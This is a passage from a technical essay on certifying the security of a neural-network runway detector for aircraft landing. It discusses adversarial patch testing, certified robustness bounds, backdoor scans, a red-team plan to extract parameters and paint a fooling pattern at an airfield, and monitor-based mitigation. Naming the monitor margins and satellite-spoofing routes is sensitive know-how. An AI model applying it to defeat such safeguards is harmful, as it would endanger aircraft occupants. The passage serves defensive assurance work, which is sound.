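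### The committee's discussion of refutation

An applicant who cannot verify a network against complete requirements has to rely more on refutation. Butcher quotes the three refutation objectives in ED-203A, which require applicants to analyse the system for new vulnerabilities, test how exposed those vulnerabilities are, and have test plans and results that cover them. The aim stated in the standard is to show "to an acceptable level of confidence" that unwanted behaviour cannot occur.

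There is no agreement on how much testing gives that confidence, even for ordinary avionics. In June 2025, Daniel Nguyen of Boeing told the committee that DO-356A lacked the detail needed for compliance. RTCA's minutes record inconsistent practices, with no standard definitions, metrics or methods for judging how effective security testing is. This was confusing suppliers and aircraft manufacturers. Nguyen proposed finding a standards body to lead the work, then analysing current methods and developing common metrics and reference tests.

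Schwindt argued that a standard should measure the thoroughness, depth and breadth of testing rather than prescribe steps, and warned that developing one would be expensive. A participant from Dassault asked whether Common Criteria would help. EASA's representative said the agency uses NIST 800-115, a US guide to security testing, in its guidelines. Nguyen was to identify who had the necessary expertise and work on a formal recommendation through the FAA's cybersecurity rulemaking committee.

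The minutes of this discussion don't mention machine learning. EASA had written in a draft of its AI concept paper that it would complete its means of compliance partly by drawing on the progress of standards groups, including this committee. A developer waiting for EASA to define adequate security tests for a neural network may therefore depend on this committee, which hasn't defined such tests for a network filter.

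### What refuting a network could involve

ED-203A lists penetration testing, fuzzing, code analysis and formal proofs among refutation activities. Some of these have close counterparts for neural networks, but fuzzing needs substantial changes. A fuzzer generates thousands of altered inputs and checks whether any make the software crash or hang. A runway detector can place the runway 25 metres to one side without doing either, so testers need the correct answer for every altered image to recognise such a failure.

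Code coverage is also little help in testing a network, because a single image can exercise all of the network's code. Butcher recommends starting a fuzzing campaign with test cases that exercise enough of the program's statements, then calculating when to stop. A network would meet that starting condition almost immediately. Butcher also describes a case in which tests with full coverage found no bugs until they were run without resetting the program between them, which exposed a memory fault.

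Attack testing is the most direct method. Testers with a copy of the network search for changes to an image that cause a dangerous output, then print or project the most effective ones in front of a real camera. If all *n* attempts fail, the highest success rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is roughly 3/*n* for large *n*. For the 21 failed decal tests the limit was 13.3%, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 failed attempts in a row. Even then, the limit would apply only to attacks designed in the same way, so it wouldn't cover a cleverer attacker who used other methods.

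The quality of the search matters as much as the number of attempts. In Theau and Ducoffe's tests, a standard attack often did worse than random guessing. According to Butcher, ED-203A doesn't require security tool qualification for tools that only execute attacks, but tools that could fail to detect vulnerabilities may need it. An attack program for neural networks executes attacks and can also fail to detect vulnerabilities. If it searches badly, testers may wrongly conclude that the network is robust.

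Testers also need to attack the converted network that runs in the landing computer. It can round numbers differently from the trained network on a server, so results from the server may not apply exactly. Repeating the strongest attacks on the aircraft hardware would show whether they do.

Certified robustness replaces the search with a proof. For a given image *x*, the developer calculates a bound *B* on how far any corner position can move:

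|*fₖ*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*) − *fₖ*(*x*; *θ*)| ≤ *B* for every output *k* and every *δ* with |*δⱼ*| ≤ *ε*

One way to find *B* is to follow the range of possible values through the network. If each input to a weighted sum changes by at most *ε*, the sum changes by at most *ε* Σ|*wᵢ*|, where *wᵢ* are the weights. The program passes that range to the next step and repeats the calculation until it reaches the corners. Each calculation uses the worst value of every input at once. That combination may be impossible, so the final bound can be much larger than any error an attacker could cause.

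Suppose the calculation gives a bound of 4 pixels. If all four corners moved that far sideways, the error at 3 kilometres would be about 2 metres. The proof covers every attack within the limit, including attacks by someone who has the parameters, and attack testing can't establish that. But it covers only the images the developer checked, and only small changes to each pixel. An orange rectangle beside the runway changes some pixels by far more than a typical *ε*, so a network poisoned to respond to one could still have excellent bounds on clean images.

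Published results in aviation are still small in scale. The filter of Rober and colleagues, which similarly calculates a range of possible positions, protected a simulated taxiing aircraft against changes of up to 0.021 per input. But its images had only 128 pixels in total, while the runway detector's camera has 4,000 pixels in each row.

Backdoor scans look for a hidden trigger, such as a small patch that shifts the predicted runway corners by the same amount in most images. A clean network may also respond to some patches, so the tester has to decide how small or effective a patch must be to count as suspicious. Investigators can then examine any suspicious patch. Finding none is weaker evidence, because the trigger may have a form the scan doesn't search for. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that some backdoors planted by a malicious trainer escape every efficient test.

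A red team, a group that plays the attacker, can carry out these steps in sequence. For the runway detector, the team might buy a used unit, extract the parameters, design a pattern, paint it at a test airfield and fly the approach. That would directly test the assumptions behind the two ratings, including how long each stage takes and whether anyone notices. A failed attempt would show only that this team did not succeed with its budget.

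A proof covers small pixel changes, attack tests cover larger patterns, and a red team may find an attack route nobody had listed. Butcher recommends combining refutation activities for this reason, and stating the limits of each in the test plan.

### Getting credit for a component

The company that built the runway detector is best placed to run most of these tests. It can contribute to the many ED-203A objectives that apply to individual items, but the aircraft manufacturer still has to do the work at its own level.

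Separate equipment approval makes this difficult. A technical standard order (TSO) sets minimum requirements for a type of equipment, regardless of the aircraft it goes into. The European version is the ETSO. According to RTCA, EASA told the committee in December 2025 that security work for such an approval should be voluntary unless the order specifies a threat condition. EASA invited industry to propose ways of getting credit for objectives at system and item level. It also said that it automatically recognises US TSO approvals without further investigation, so European approval of the equipment doesn't show that anyone examined its security.

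Some evidence would transfer well from supplier to manufacturer if the supplier expressed it in terms the manufacturer could use. For example, the supplier can state that no predicted runway corner moves by more than 4 pixels under a certain set of changes. The manufacturer, which knows the camera's mounting and the approach path, can convert the pixels into metres and compare them with the width of the runway. It could not do this with a statement such as "robust to adversarial attack".

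The difficulty score doesn't transfer as easily. How hard a pattern is to place may vary by airport, and a detector with a navigation monitor may need less resistance than one without. The supplier could instead report what the testers had access to, how long they worked and what they achieved, and leave the scoring to the manufacturer.

### Assurance grades for AI

Several people have proposed separate grades for AI security. *AI-DAL* (Cox, 2024), written for the OWASP AI Exchange, an AI security project, adapts aviation's DALs for AI in any industry. The grade depends on the harm a failure could do to the larger system that contains the AI, the organisation running it, and people or society. Grade E, for failures with no effect, falls outside regulation. Grade D covers inconvenience to users and the costs of recovering from an incident. Grade C includes economic, social or emotional harm,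 and the failure of larger systems that aren't critical.

Cox wants regulators to have a standard set of documents they can review quickly. The paper argues that applying the strictest methods to every AI product would be unreasonable, citing estimates that safety-critical software can cost 20 to 30 times as much to develop as ordinary software. This argument makes sense for industries without severity grades, but aviation already has them. Calling the runway detector an "AI-DAL A" system would repeat the analysts' rating of a wrong position as catastrophic.

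The Aerospace Industries Association's request is closer to what aviation lacks, because it concerns graded assurance for work unique to AI, such as protecting training data. EASA similarly plans to use the SAL to decide how strictly its security objectives apply. Both approaches would require more of developers whose functions are more dangerous, but neither provides a measure of how well the finished network resists attack.

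A useful grade would have to specify both. At the lowest level, the developer might control its data and test against published attacks. At the highest, an independent team might attack the network with full knowledge of its parameters, and the developer might have to prove bounds on the network's outputs. These steps are easier to check than a score for attacker skill. Without the metrics that the committee found missing in June 2025, however, two companies could still claim the same grade after very different amounts of testing.

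### Letting the architecture carry the burden

A manufacturer could avoid rating the network by assuming that an attacker can always fool it and ensuring that the aircraft stays safe anyway. Safety engineers already reason this way. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) explains that a function's DAL depends on the severity of its failure and on possible mitigations in the system's architecture. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) likewise pairs inherently safe design with error detection during operation.

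For the runway detector, the main protection would be the satellite navigation monitor. Let *c* be the sideways position from the camera, *s* the one from the satellite receiver and *t* the true one. The monitor warns the crew if *c* and *s* differ by more than 8 metres, so without a warning:

|*c* − *t*| ≤ |*c* − *s*| + |*s* − *t*| ≤ 8 + |*s* − *t*|

If the receiver is accurate to 3 metres, the camera's error is at most 11. With 4 metres allowed for imperfect steering and 5 for the distance from the centre of the aircraft to its outer wheels, the wheels stay within 20 metres of the centreline, and the runway edge is at 22.5. This bound holds for any pattern, backdoor or altered weight that affects only the detector, and it still holds after retraining. The margin is only 2.5 metres, so if false warnings led the manufacturer to raise the limit from 8 metres to 12, the wheels could be 24 metres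 from the centreline, off the runway.

The sideways comparison also does not check height. An attacker who made the runway appear further below the aircraft could cause a hard landing, or a touchdown short of the runway, without any sideways error. The designer would need a similar limit for height, perhaps using a radio altimeter, which measures the distance to the ground. Each output that the autopilot uses needs its own check, and the warning must come early enough for the crew to climb away.

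The threat tree shows what remains to be rated. Let *N* stand for fooling the network, *R* for deceiving the receiver and *M* for defeating the monitor. The wrong position *T* requires:

*T* = *N* and (*R* or *M*)

Giving the network no credit means treating *N* as certain, which leaves *R* or *M*, both of which involve conventional equipment. Suppose the monitor's protections score 24 points, but forging the satellite signal scores only 18 (5 for preparation, 6 for the window and 7 for execution). The design does not meet the requirement for a catastrophic condition, and reaching that result does not require rating the network.

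To succeed, the attacker would probably have to forge the signal and also make the camera wrong by a matching amount. That added difficulty deserves some points, but to assign them the applicant would have to rate how hard the network is to steer, which it was trying to avoid.

The alternative is more conventional equipment. Inertial sensors, which track the aircraft's own motion, could reveal a sudden jump in the satellite position but might miss a slow drift. A radio landing beam would give the monitor another independent source. At an airport with such a beam, the camera can still make the position more precise or cover a brief loss of signal, and the network needs little or no credit for security. For a landing in fog at an airport without a beam, the manufacturer would have to show that the satellite signal is hard enough to forge, or provide evidence about the network itself.
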